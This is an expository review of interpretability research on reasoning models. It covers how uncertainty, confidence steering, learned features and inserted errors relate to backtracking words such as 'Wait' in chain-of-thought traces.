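If uncertainty makes a model reflect, uncertain traces should also be longer. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone predicts errors, mainly in four 32-billion-parameter models on ten sets of questions. For one of these models, trace length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.728. Counting how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared, including words such as "maybe", worked about as well (0.738). The two measures were strongly correlated (median above 0.8). The researchers argue that these high-entropy words express the model's uncertainty and help explain why length predicts errors.

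They also checked whether length was only tracking difficulty. On 10,000 mathematics problems, length still predicted correctness better than chance within each difficulty level, so difficulty as GPT-4o rated it does not fully explain the link. But problems at the same level still differ in how much work they need, and they did not compare attempts at the same problem.

Counting words of doubt may add little to what length already tells us about whether an answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after a regression removed the effect of length. Because reflection itself makes a trace longer, the regression also removed some of the effect of reflection. Dividing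 the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. Length predicted correctness about equally well in models with reasoning switched on and in models without it, so it may partly measure how much working a problem needs.

Length can distort uncertainty measures too. *U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment with longer and longer stretches of irrelevant counting before a fixed answer. As the counting grew longer, estimates that combined token-level uncertainty in different ways moved in opposite directions.

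Some evidence suggests that doubt and self-correction don't simply rise together. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports regressions that control for problem, model and trace length. On H-ARC, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts contained more hedging per thousand characters than right ones but did not differ significantly in self-correction. On a second task, neither measure differed significantly. *SELFDOUBT* uses the same distinction to estimate uncertainty. It measures whether explicit checking offsets the doubt expressed in a trace. A direction computed from both hedging and checking would mix two behaviours that may indicate different things about the answer.

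### Conflict with an early guess

Uncertainty may also depend on the model's initial guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a model forms a quick guess from the question and reflects more when its reasoning leads away from that guess. To measure the guess, they had three models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then calculated how far these answers were from the final answer the model gave after reasoning.

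They split each dataset's questions into a small-deviation half and a large-deviation half. Traces in the large-deviation half were 21% to 43% longer in the main results, and reflection words became more frequent as the deviation grew. The number of tokens before the first answer was nearly the same at every level of deviation. The researchers infer that the problems were similarly complex and that most of the extra length came from rechecking. This check on difficulty is useful, but two problems can take equally long to answer and still differ in how likely the model is to get them wrong.

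They also ran two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model produced its first answer. The text after that answer became 31% to 54% shorter, while accuracy fell slightly on simple tasks and rose on harder ones. Deleting the question weakens the early guess, but it also stops the model from rereading the question to check its work, so the weaker guess may explain little of the effect.

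The second intervention changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave right or wrong answers to particular letter-counting questions, then compared it with versions trained on statements about other questions. Wrong statements lengthened the average response from 356 to 455 tokens, while right ones shortened it from 601 to 412. Because the comparison versions were also fine-tuned, a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain these changes, which supports a causal role for the guess.

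But the study doesn't separate conflict from low confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the deviation is the share of direct answers that differ from the final one, so it also measures how little confidence the model had in that final answer before reasoning. If the direct answers are spread evenly over four options, the deviation is 75%. If they all give the same wrong option and the final answer is different, it is 100%. An unsure model and a confidently mistaken one can therefore both have a large deviation. Semantic entropy would distinguish them, since it is high in the first case and zero in the second. If confident wrong guesses also led to extra reflection, this would suggest that something other than initial uncertainty can trigger it, though the conflict could still make the model uncertain later.

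### What correlation can and cannot decide

Higher entropy before reflection is consistent with the same-variable, upstream-cause and common-cause accounts, and an undetected run of reflection words could also produce it. The entropy gap in *ReflCtrl* is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that reflection is unrelated to uncertainty, and only if such runs are ruled out.

Comparing many attempts at the same problem would narrow the possibilities. If a reliable measure of uncertainty did not rise before reflection, that kind of uncertainty would be an unlikely trigger. If it did rise, difficulty could not be the whole explanation, but the model might reflect because it is uncertain, or a detected error might separately cause both the uncertainty and the reflection. Telling these apart requires lowering the model's confidence directly and seeing whether it reflects more.

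## Steering confidence to change backtracking

Cheng and colleagues changed a reasoning model's confidence in an answer it had just proposed, without changing the text of the trace, and measured whether the model became more likely to backtrack. In three 32-billion-parameter models, lowering confidence made backtracking much more likely. Cheng and colleagues also pushed the models towards or away from backtracking and measured their stated confidence. Pushing them towards backtracking lowered it only slightly.

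### Answer proposals and the confidence query

An answer proposal is a sentence that gives an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop reasoning. In the duck problem, each sentence that states $18 as the answer would count, but a guess such as "maybe it's 18" would not. The researchers used a language model to pick out the proposals and agreed with about 89% of its choices in a hand-labelled sample.

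The traces came from Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made four attempts at up to 200 problems from each of five sets: AIME 2026, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), OMEGA-500 (harder mathematics), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

The model keeps reasoning after each mid-trace proposal and commits to its answer at the last one. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" directly followed 52% to 62% of mid-trace proposals, depending on the model, but fewer than 2% of final ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how likely the model was to backtrack by adding up the probabilities of such words as the next token.

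To measure confidence, they added a sentence after the proposal: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one:

confidence = Σₖ k · p(k)

A model that gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4 has a confidence of 8.4, the probability-weighted average. Kumaran and colleagues found that models evaluate short factual answers before anyone asks about them. If reasoning models do the same, asking for their confidence may retrieve a judgement that already exists when they propose an answer.

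### What each direction changes

The confidence direction is the difference in mean activations between 100 proposals with above-median confidence and 100 with below-median confidence, taken at the last token of the query. The commitment direction is the difference in activations between final and mid-trace proposals, taken at the last token of the proposal. The commitment direction is a behaviour direction because its labelling depends only on what the model did next.

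To steer, the researchers replaced an activation h with

h + α · n · v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the residual stream at that point in the network, and α sets the strength. They tested backtracking by steering at the last token of a proposal, and stated confidence by steering at the last token of the query. After choosing the best layer and strength on separate data, they tested each direction on 500 proposals per model, about half of them final.

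The table gives the gap between the results of adding and subtracting a direction. The first number in each cell is the gap in backtracking probability (at most 1), and the second is the gap in stated confidence (at most 9). The last two rows are controls.

| Direction | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.585, 4.72 | 0.645, 4.29 | 0.744, 6.09 |
| Commitment | 0.556, 1.08 | 0.641, 1.22 | 0.814, 0.56 |
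| Backtracking probability | 0.786, 0.41 | 0.954, 0.73 | 0.945, 1.08 |
| Position-matched confidence | 0.506, 4.69 | 0.561, 2.73 | 0.695, 6.13 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of backtracking 91% to 105% as much as the commitment direction did, although the researchers had fitted the confidence direction to a different property at a different token. In Olmo 3, subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability of a backtracking word by 36 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 points. The commitment direction changed stated confidence only 9% to 29% as much as the confidence direction did.

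Steering with the commitment direction changes stated confidence only weakly. The effect is more visible when the direction is added, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the confidence scale's upper limit. A proposal that starts at 8 can rise by only 1 point, which makes the confidence direction look less effective than it is. But the commitment direction still has a clear effect on the third of proposals with the lowest initial confidence, which have plenty of room to rise. In Qwen 3, it raised their stated confidence by 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the confidence direction. In the distilled model, the figures were 0.4 and 1.9.

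### Controls for the next word, position and random disturbance

The confidence query might only measure whether the model is about to write "Wait", in which case a direction fitted to the answers would just be a backtracking direction. To test this, the researchers computed a third direction from proposals with backtracking probabilities above and below 0.5. It changed backtracking more than any other direction but had little effect on stated confidence. The confidence direction must therefore contain information beyond the probability of the next word.

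The second control was for position. Stated confidence tends to rise through a trace, so high-confidence proposals come later on average. On a scale from 0 for the first proposal in a trace to 1 for the last, the average positions of high- and low-confidence proposals differed by about 0.27. The researchers sorted proposals into four groups by position (first, early half, late half and final) and took equal numbers of high- and low-confidence examples from each. This reduced the difference in position by 83%, and the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. In Qwen 3, however, its effect on stated confidence fell by more than a third.

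Cheng and colleagues report no results for steering along random directions, which matters because some of their steering was very strong. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the average activation. If the two are at right angles, steering rotates the activation by 45 degrees, so the doubts about unnatural states are fairly serious here.

Still, general damage to the model would not produce this pattern. It should make backtracking less likely where it was nearly certain and more likely where it was nearly impossible. Subtracting the confidence direction from Olmo 3 raised the probability of backtracking at both mid-trace and final proposals, and adding it lowered the probability at both. The effect also grew with steering strength. At mid-trace proposals where the model was about to backtrack, adding the direction lowered the probability by 27 to 46 points at α = 0.5 and by 48 to 71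 points at α = 1.

A direction based on a model's self-reports doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight random directions of matched size per model as a baseline. It compared answers to questionnaires about risk with choices in two games, one about turning over cards and one about inflating a balloon. Directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the choices in none of 40. Directions based on the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

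Risk-taking therefore shows no reliable transfer in either direction, so the one-way transfer from confidence to backtracking is more informative. Confidence may be more directly related to the decision to backtrack than a personality description is, because the model is rating the answer it is about to keep or reconsider.

In the risk study, one kind of direction, based on instructions to take or avoid risk in a specific game, did seem to affect both questionnaire answers and choices. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues from it, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities, it kept only 32% of its effect on behaviour. The confidence direction could contain a similar cue, because high confidence corresponds to a high digit. Cheng and colleagues checked this by also asking for confidence as a number from 1 to 100 or as "low", "medium" or "high". On AIME problems, the three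 formats ranked proposals almost identically, and their directions had similar effects on backtracking in Olmo 3. A preference for large digits is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on backtracking.

### How far apart the directions are

In the ten layers around the best one for steering backtracking, the confidence and commitment directions had an average cosine of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a baseline for such values. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Olmo 3 32B has 5,120 entries, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), so the standard deviation is

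1 / √5120 ≈ 0.014

The average cosine is therefore about two standard deviations from zero and the maximum nearly nine. This baseline probably makes the overlap look more significant than it is, because it assumes that all directions are equally likely. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so directions computed from them overlap more by chance. If most of the variation lay in 200 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.07, and the maximum of 0.122 would be less than two standard deviations from zero. The overlap is small either way, since a cosine of 0.122 means that the directions share only 1.5% of their squared length.

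A low cosine doesn't prove that two directions represent different variables. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that changing some components of an activation has no effect on later layers, at least for small changes. Adding such a component to a steering vector changes its angle but not its effect. If the vector has length 1 and the added component is perpendicular to it with length 5, the cosine between the original and the sum is only 0.20, yet both steer the model in the same way.

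Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They compared vectors extracted by two methods for traits such as politeness, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either produced similar outputs. Vectors that point in such different directions may have given similar outputs because neither had much effect.

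The confidence and commitment directions have very different effects on stated confidence. This is better evidence that they are distinct than the angle between them, because two vectors with the same effects could still have a low cosine if they differed in components that don't affect the model's output.

The low cosine is more useful for ruling out a mixture, in which one part of the confidence direction affects stated confidence and another affects backtracking. The two might be joined only because confident proposals tend to come where the model stops. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. In its thought experiment, a language model uses whether a noun is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". The model also has a neuron that records the noun's gender, which nothing else in the model uses. A method that looks for one feature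 can combine this neuron with the direction for number, and changing the combined feature makes it look as if gender controls the verb. The paper reports such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, found with a trained search rather than differences in means.

If the backtracking part of such a mixture were the commitment direction, steering with the confidence direction at full strength would be like steering with the commitment direction at no more than 12% of full strength. That is unlikely to have an equally large effect on backtracking. The mixture could still include another direction that affects the next word, most obviously the one fitted to backtracking probability, but Cheng and colleagues don't report its cosine with the confidence direction.

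### Effects on the rest of the trace

To test whether steering affects more than the next word, Cheng and colleagues steered every new token as the models continued from each proposal, using lower strengths. The table shows changes in the number of tokens and further proposals after a mid-trace proposal, compared with unsteered continuations. The accuracy changes, in percentage points, cover mid-trace and final proposals together.

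| Model and direction | Towards commitment: tokens, proposals, accuracy | Towards backtracking: tokens, proposals, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | −1,906, −6.2, −0.6 | +3,472, +6.0, +0.2 |
| Olmo 3, commitment | −695, −4.4, −0.5 | +1,342, +9.5, −0.1 |
| Qwen 3, confidence | −618, −2.0, −0.6 | +2,183, +4.9, −0.7 |
| Qwen 3, commitment | −386, −2.4, −0.2 | +797, +6.4, −0.3 |
| Distilled, confidence | −1,446, −4.4, 0.0 | +1,877, +3.3, −1.2 |
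| Distilled, commitment | −1,657, −6.4, −0.4 | +3,193, +4.7, −2.9 |

Averaged over the three models, raising confidence removed 4.2 proposals and 1,323 tokens, and lowering it added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little, but this is weak evidence that steering preserves accuracy, because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it nearly constant. Lowering Qwen 3's confidence at twice the strength used for these results reduced its accuracy by 41 points.

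The confidence and commitment directions seem to produce different kinds of extra reasoning. In Olmo 3, lowering confidence added about 580 tokens for each extra proposal, while steering away from commitment added about 140. The figures for Qwen 3 were about 440 and 125. This suggests that a less confident model does more work before it proposes an answer again, whereas steering away from commitment mostly makes the model restate the answer and object to it. The distilled model doesn't fit this pattern, with about 570 tokens per extra proposal for confidence and 675 for commitment.

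In one GSM8K example, the distilled model had to work out how much Carrie spent on lunch if she paid with 140 quarters and three fifths of her ten twenty-dollar notes. It had correctly added $35 and $120 to get $155. Without steering, it confidently restated the answer and stopped. When the researchers lowered its confidence, it gave the same answer, reread the problem, found nothing wrong, and then wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again". This extra check of a correct answer was much like the one in the duck problem.

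The extra checks rarely corrected anything. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on problems where the model had found the right answer at some point in its attempts. Without steering, 16% to 17% of continuations ended with the right answer. Lowering confidence raised this to 18% or 19%, and raising confidence reduced it to between 11% and 15%. Lowering confidence also made the models abandon correct answers slightly more often. These results come from only 40 to 68 proposals per model, so differences of a few points could be noise.

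In ordinary use, nobody marks the proposals in advance, so the researchers also raised confidence slightly (α = 0.1) from the first token. Traces became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Only Olmo 3's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering cut that drop from 2.3 points to 0.7, but also halved the reduction in trace length. Some of the early doubt evidently helps on hard problems, though Olmo 3's 5-point drop on AIME 2026 is based on only 30 problems.

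### Rewriting the proposal

Confident wording alone might make a model stop, whatever its internal state. Cheng and colleagues took mid-trace proposals that the model was about to follow with a backtracking word. They replaced each proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or added a confident or neutral sentence after it. The table compares these edits with steering, which added the confidence direction only at the last token of the proposal. Changes are in percentage points, for Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and the distilled model in that order.

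| Change at the proposal | Probability of a backtracking word | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +1.0, +0.9, −6.2 | +3.0, +6.6, +15.2 |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.3, −3.4, −10.8 | +6.2, +18.2, +23.8 |
| Add a confident sentence | −2.7, −13.9, −31.0 | +15.9, +27.3, +44.2 |
| Add the confidence direction (α = 1) | −47.9, −70.3, −70.8 | +10.5, +15.6, +26.2 |

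Replacing the proposal had little effect on the next word in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, so confident wording alone can't explain the confidence direction's effect. Adding a confident sentence ended the reasoning more often than steering did. Much of the added sentence's effect seems to come from repetition, since a neutral sentence that only restated the answer produced 39% to 67% of that effect. Models often state an answer twice just before they stop, so a second statement may be a cue to finish.

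The size of the effect also depends on the measure, as the two columns show. Steering lowered Qwen 3's probability of an immediate backtracking word from 83% to 13%, but it raised the share of cases in which reasoning ended within 128 tokens only from 7% to 22%. In most cases the model kept reasoning without first writing "Wait". Steering at a single token therefore changes how the next step begins much more than whether there is one, and the results for whole continuations are better evidence about backtracking.

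Hedged wording affected the next word more than confident wording did. Replacing a final proposal with a hedge such as "Perhaps the answer is X" raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. The hedge may have this effect directly, because "but" naturally follows a hedge, or it may work by lowering the model's confidence. Asking the model to rate its confidence after each edit would help separate these explanations.

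### Confidence in traces without steering

In ordinary traces, stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether the model will commit. Across all models and datasets, its rank correlation with commitment was 0.15. This is about a quarter of the highest possible value, which was 0.59 rather than 1 because commitment is a yes-or-no outcome. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

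Measuring confidence relative to each trace's average raised the overall correlation to 0.22. Problem difficulty is constant within a trace, so it can't fully explain the correlation. But the final proposal always comes last, so anything that rises steadily through a trace would correlate with it.

The entropy of the proposal sentence was not significantly related to whether the model committed, whereas *ReflCtrl* found an entropy gap before reflections. The two results concern entropy at different moments, and a sentence that restates a known answer may have low entropy whatever the model does next.

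In two of the models, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, projections on the confidence direction correlated more strongly with commitment (0.49 and 0.64) than the stated rating did on the same proposals (0.33 and 0.26). The difference was greatest in traces with wrong answers, where the rating had almost no relationship with commitment but the projections still had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. Models may therefore encode information about their readiness to stop that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

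In the distilled model, the projection had zero correlation with commitment but was correlated with backtracking probability (−0.46). The confidence direction also had its largest effect on backtracking probability in this model. The direction seems to be related to the next word in this model but not to whether the trace is about to end. Adding a direction can therefore have a strong effect even when natural differences along it don't predict the outcome.

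Cheng and colleagues note that Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, while the distilled model did not. They suggest this kind of training might strengthen the link between confidence and commitment. This is only a hypothesis, since the comparison involves just three models. Testing it would require following one model through its training.

High confidence may be enough to make a model stop reasoning, but it isn't necessary. The models occasionally stopped without it, after a remark about how long they had already spent, and gave their current answer.

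### What could explain the asymmetry

In all three models, the two directions were far from parallel, and steering transferred well only from confidence to backtracking. These results contradict the same-variable account and fit the upstream-cause account. The abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, in which steering confidence changed how often a model declined to answer, also fit the upstream-cause account.

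But the commitment direction may have failed to change confidence because it acts too close to the output. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to a vector to show which words the vector would make more likely. For the commitment direction in Olmo 3, these included "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the tag that closes the reasoning at the other. For the confidence direction, they included "questionable" and "flawless". The commitment direction's effect on backtracking also stayed nearly constant up to the last layers, whereas the confidence direction's effect peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

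If a vector mainly makes "But" more likely, we have no reason to expect it to change which digit the model chooses when asked for its confidence. The asymmetry would then be little evidence about whether a deeper readiness to backtrack affects confidence. This wouldn't support the same-variable account, because a direction for the next word isn't an uncertainty direction either. It would support the surface-cue account of the commitment direction, and give us reason to suspect that other directions fitted to behaviour just before a "Wait" also reflect surface cues.

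The different token positions could also matter. The researchers fitted the confidence direction at the end of the query and the commitment direction at the end of the proposal, then tested each at the other's position. The confidence direction still worked, so a change of position doesn't necessarily prevent transfer. But the model may have already computed its rating by the end of the query, leaving little for the commitment direction to change. A fairer test would add the commitment direction at the proposal and ask for a rating afterwards. If the model stores its evaluation there, any effect should appear in the later rating.

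The most serious gap in the case for the upstream-cause account is that the evidence may not separate confidence from problem difficulty. Cheng and colleagues split proposals at the median confidence for a whole dataset and don't report matching them by problem, so the high-confidence group probably contains more proposals from easy problems. For Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, the direction with the largest effect on backtracking came from AIME 2026, where the training data was about 45 traces from at most 30 problems, so a few easy problems could have supplied much of the high-confidence group.

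If the confidence direction partly encodes difficulty, subtracting it might make the model treat the problem as harder, which could separately lower its confidence and make it backtrack. The common-cause account predicts this, and also predicts that the commitment direction would have no effect on confidence. The position control doesn't rule this out, because it matched proposals by their position in the trace but not by problem. The high cosines between confidence directions from different datasets (at least 0.85) don't rule it out either, since all of the directions could contain the same share of difficulty. However, Gjølbye and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Steering a smaller reasoning model along a difficulty direction had no more effect on length than steering along a random one, although their difficulty direction may have been a poor one.

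Miao and Ungar avoided this problem in their steering experiments by comparing activations within each question. They asked every question with 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions to get a steering direction. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with this direction moved its average stated confidence on MATH problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. But the high-confidence and low-confidence activations for a question came from different prompts, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to sound confident. They didn't test whether steering with it changes backtracking.

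The traces that Cheng and colleagues collected contain many proposals for each problem, so researchers could run a cleaner version of the experiment without special prompts by matching high- and low-confidence proposals by problem and position. If the resulting direction still changed backtracking about as much as the original, difficulty could not explain the transfer. If most of the effect disappeared, the common-cause account would become the better explanation.

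## Other triggers of backtracking

Lowering a model's confidence makes it backtrack more, but this doesn't show that low confidence causes most backtracking in ordinary traces. Researchers have looked for other triggers in the activations shortly before a model backtracks and in its responses to inserted errors.

### A direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues looked for the trigger earlier in the text than most studies do. They applied Venhoff and colleagues' labelling and averaging method to 300 traces from the 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but took the layer-10 activations from tokens further before each backtracking sentence. Steering worked best with activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before that sentence, a range that usually covers the start of the previous sentence.

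If the previous sentence ends in a wrong result, the model hasn't written that result at this point, so the direction probably doesn't represent the discovery of the error. It could represent doubt built up over earlier sentences, or a type of sentence that "Wait" often follows, such as a proposed answer.

Ward and colleagues also ran the same traces through Llama 3.1 8B, the reasoning model's base model, and computed a direction from its activations. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first and was about as good at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and reasoning training apparently taught the model to act on it.

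For comparison, they steered with the average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and directions for deduction and for setting up the problem. The backtracking direction raised the frequency of "wait" far more than any of these. Random noise also raised it while the text stayed coherent. This effect was small, but it makes the lack of random controls in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more of a concern.

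Logit lens results provide some evidence that the direction doesn't work simply by making "Wait" more likely. At layer 10, the base-model direction had no significant positive effect on the scores for "wait" and "but". Directions from later layers did raise those scores but were worse at inducing backtracking. However, the main measure of success was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". At the strongest steering in the label check, GPT-4o classed only 48% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, compared with 63% without steering. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from sentences that use the word without backtracking.

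The direction was also present through much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues therefore regard the direction as only one of several heuristics.

In an Alignment Forum post, Ward, Lin and colleagues write that they investigated whether the direction represents something abstract like uncertainty, and that the results were inconclusive. The labels may have made this harder to settle, because GPT-4o sometimes labelled sentences as uncertainty estimation when the researchers considered them backtracking. Finding the direction in a base model isn't evidence against uncertainty, because Lugoloobi and Russell could decode problem difficulty from a small base model. Both difficulty and uncertainty therefore remain candidates for what the direction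 represents.

### Features that raise or lower "Wait"

Troitskii and colleagues searched the same reasoning model without deciding in advance what the trigger might be. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Theirs had 32,768 features and covered layer 15 of the reasoning model and its base model. They cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and estimated each feature's contribution to the probability of that word:

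contribution = P(wait) − P(wait with the feature set to zero)

They approximated this difference with gradients, which gave the two groups of 50 features described earlier.

Features that raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But". Those that lowered it were active in more varied contexts, including returning to an earlier step, wrapping up and expressing uncertainty. At least some features active during expressions of uncertainty therefore make "wait" less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty and backtracking are one variable. However, "wait" may be less likely there only because the model has just started to write a hedge and is finishing its sentence.

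More of the features that make "wait" less likely were specific to the reasoning model than of those that make it more likely, though the researchers warn that the method for classifying features this way is imperfect. Training may have taught the model to suppress a "wait" as well as to produce one. A model could then backtrack because something that normally suppresses backtracking is absent, even if its confidence hasn't changed.

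They also steered with four of the features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens of 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model had originally solved. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% with the three features that make "wait" less likely, and 61% with the one that makes it more likely. All four made the typical trace longer, by 21% to 45%, so a feature's effect on "wait" is a poor predictor of its effect on the amount of reasoning.

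### A circuit with several parts

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes a whole circuit for backtracking in one model. Only its abstract seems to be public. The circuit has four parts: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the current line of reasoning is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an output part that produces the interrupting word. The base model already has every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning adds. This agrees with the finding by Ward and colleagues that reasoning training uses something already present.

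Removing the internal signal that drives the decision to backtrack roughly halved backtracking without changing accuracy, in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning. The abstract doesn't include the accuracy figures, the names of the models or an explanation of what the sensor responds to. The conclusion that backtracking doesn't improve accuracy may also depend on the model and the problems, since subtracting the reflection direction in *ReflCtrl* lowered smaller models' accuracy on competition mathematics by several points.

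The evaluator seems similar to confidence in the current line of reasoning, which would make confidence one of two inputs to the decision. The inputs combine differently in different domains, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the sign in each one. If the sign really reverses, the same evaluation could encourage backtracking in one domain and discourage it in another, which shouldn't happen if the backtracking signal is just uncertainty.

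Interventions reproduced the gate only when they acted along many directions, not just a few. Yet Ward et al. and Cheng et al. each induced backtracking by steering along a single direction. Those directions may act on the gate's inputs or on the output part, so the steering results don't show that the decision itself lies along one direction.

Half of the backtracking remained after the removal, either because the removal was incomplete or because backtracking has other triggers. Earlier backtracking may be one. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that only 3% to 10% of the pieces of a trace are backtracking, but that these pieces tend to occur close together. A model that has just written "Wait" might be more likely to write it again, although lasting doubt or a hard problem would also produce such clusters.

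### Being unsure and detecting an error

Error detection is the main alternative to general uncertainty as a trigger of backtracking. Detecting an error gives a model information about a particular step, for example that 3 + 4 is not 6. But a model can be uncertain without such information, even when every step is correct.

Being unsure of an answer and detecting an error in it both lower a model's confidence in that answer, so a drop in confidence alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a model gives its answer a 50% chance of being right when it is unsure and a 2% chance after it has detected an error. The entropy over the two outcomes, right and wrong, is 0.69 nats in the first case and 0.10 nats in the second. The model that has detected the error is less confident in the answer but more certain about whether the answer is right.

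Next-token entropy may not show this difference. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on synthetic chains of reasoning and found that two inconsistent steps led to a nearly even spread over the possible outputs. The models had an internal consistency check, but its visible effect was high entropy. Error detection could therefore partly explain the raised entropy before reflections in *ReflCtrl*.

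A model can check its work without estimating its uncertainty. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model trained to combine numbers to reach a target. When the model's reasoning reached the right result, 33 of its 576 attention heads (the units that read from earlier tokens) gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number. Disabling such heads could disable verification. Comparing a result with a target is a much simpler trigger than doubt, but most problems don't state the answer in advance.

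In a maze, the need to turn back can also be clear from the situation. *BODHI* (2026) tested whether training that reduces semantic entropy also reduces backtracking, using about 2,500 dead ends from which models could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. The training did not reduce backtracking, and models trained by reinforcement learning were better at it than distilled ones. A low-entropy model can evidently still turn back when its position requires it.

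Two of the interventions proposed earlier would separate these triggers. The first is to lower the model's confidence when its answer is correct. Cheng and colleagues in effect did this, and the model rechecked its answer, so doubt alone can cause rechecking. The second is to insert a harmless error while holding confidence constant. If the model returns to that particular step, general doubt is a poor explanation. Existing experiments with inserted errors don't hold confidence constant, so they test this only indirectly.

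### Errors inserted into traces

An informal experiment with a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 compared pairs of truncated reasoning traces that differed in a single number, which was wrong in one version. The difference in mean activations between the versions gave a direction that was strongly active on the wrong number. Holding this direction at a high value made the model correct itself where there was no mistake, and holding it at a low value made the model ignore real mistakes. The direction was also active on some errors the model made on its own and never acknowledged.

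The problem, the position and nearly all the wording are the same within each pair, so they cannot explain the direction. A sudden loss of confidence still could explain it, because a wrong number makes a wrong answer more likely. The direction might also represent only an upcoming "Wait", since the experiment kept only the 44% of pairs in which the change made words like that much more probable. The best evidence against this is that the direction is also active on errors the model never corrects.

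Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found many cases of recovery without backtracking. They inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the duck problem, into the reasoning of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model carried that error through its trace and concluded that Janet makes $20, but then gave the correct final answer of $18.

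Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems with inserted errors, and openly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it silently in 20.1% and openly in 42.7%. If silent correction means that the model has detected the error, then detection often doesn't lead to backtracking, and how often it does varies widely between models.

The model might instead have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls a similar outcome "silent bypass". Phan and colleagues argue against this explanation because the model still recovered when they hid the question and when they made the final answer begin by referring to the earlier thinking. But a trace often repeats the numbers in the problem, so the model may still be able to solve it again with the question hidden.

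Models rarely recovered from their own errors. On the original grade-school problems, 5% to 11% of the traces with a wrong conclusion led to a correct final answer. A model probably tends to make errors it can't recognise or fix, whereas an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to recognise. Experiments with inserted errors may therefore exaggerate the role of error detection in ordinary backtracking.

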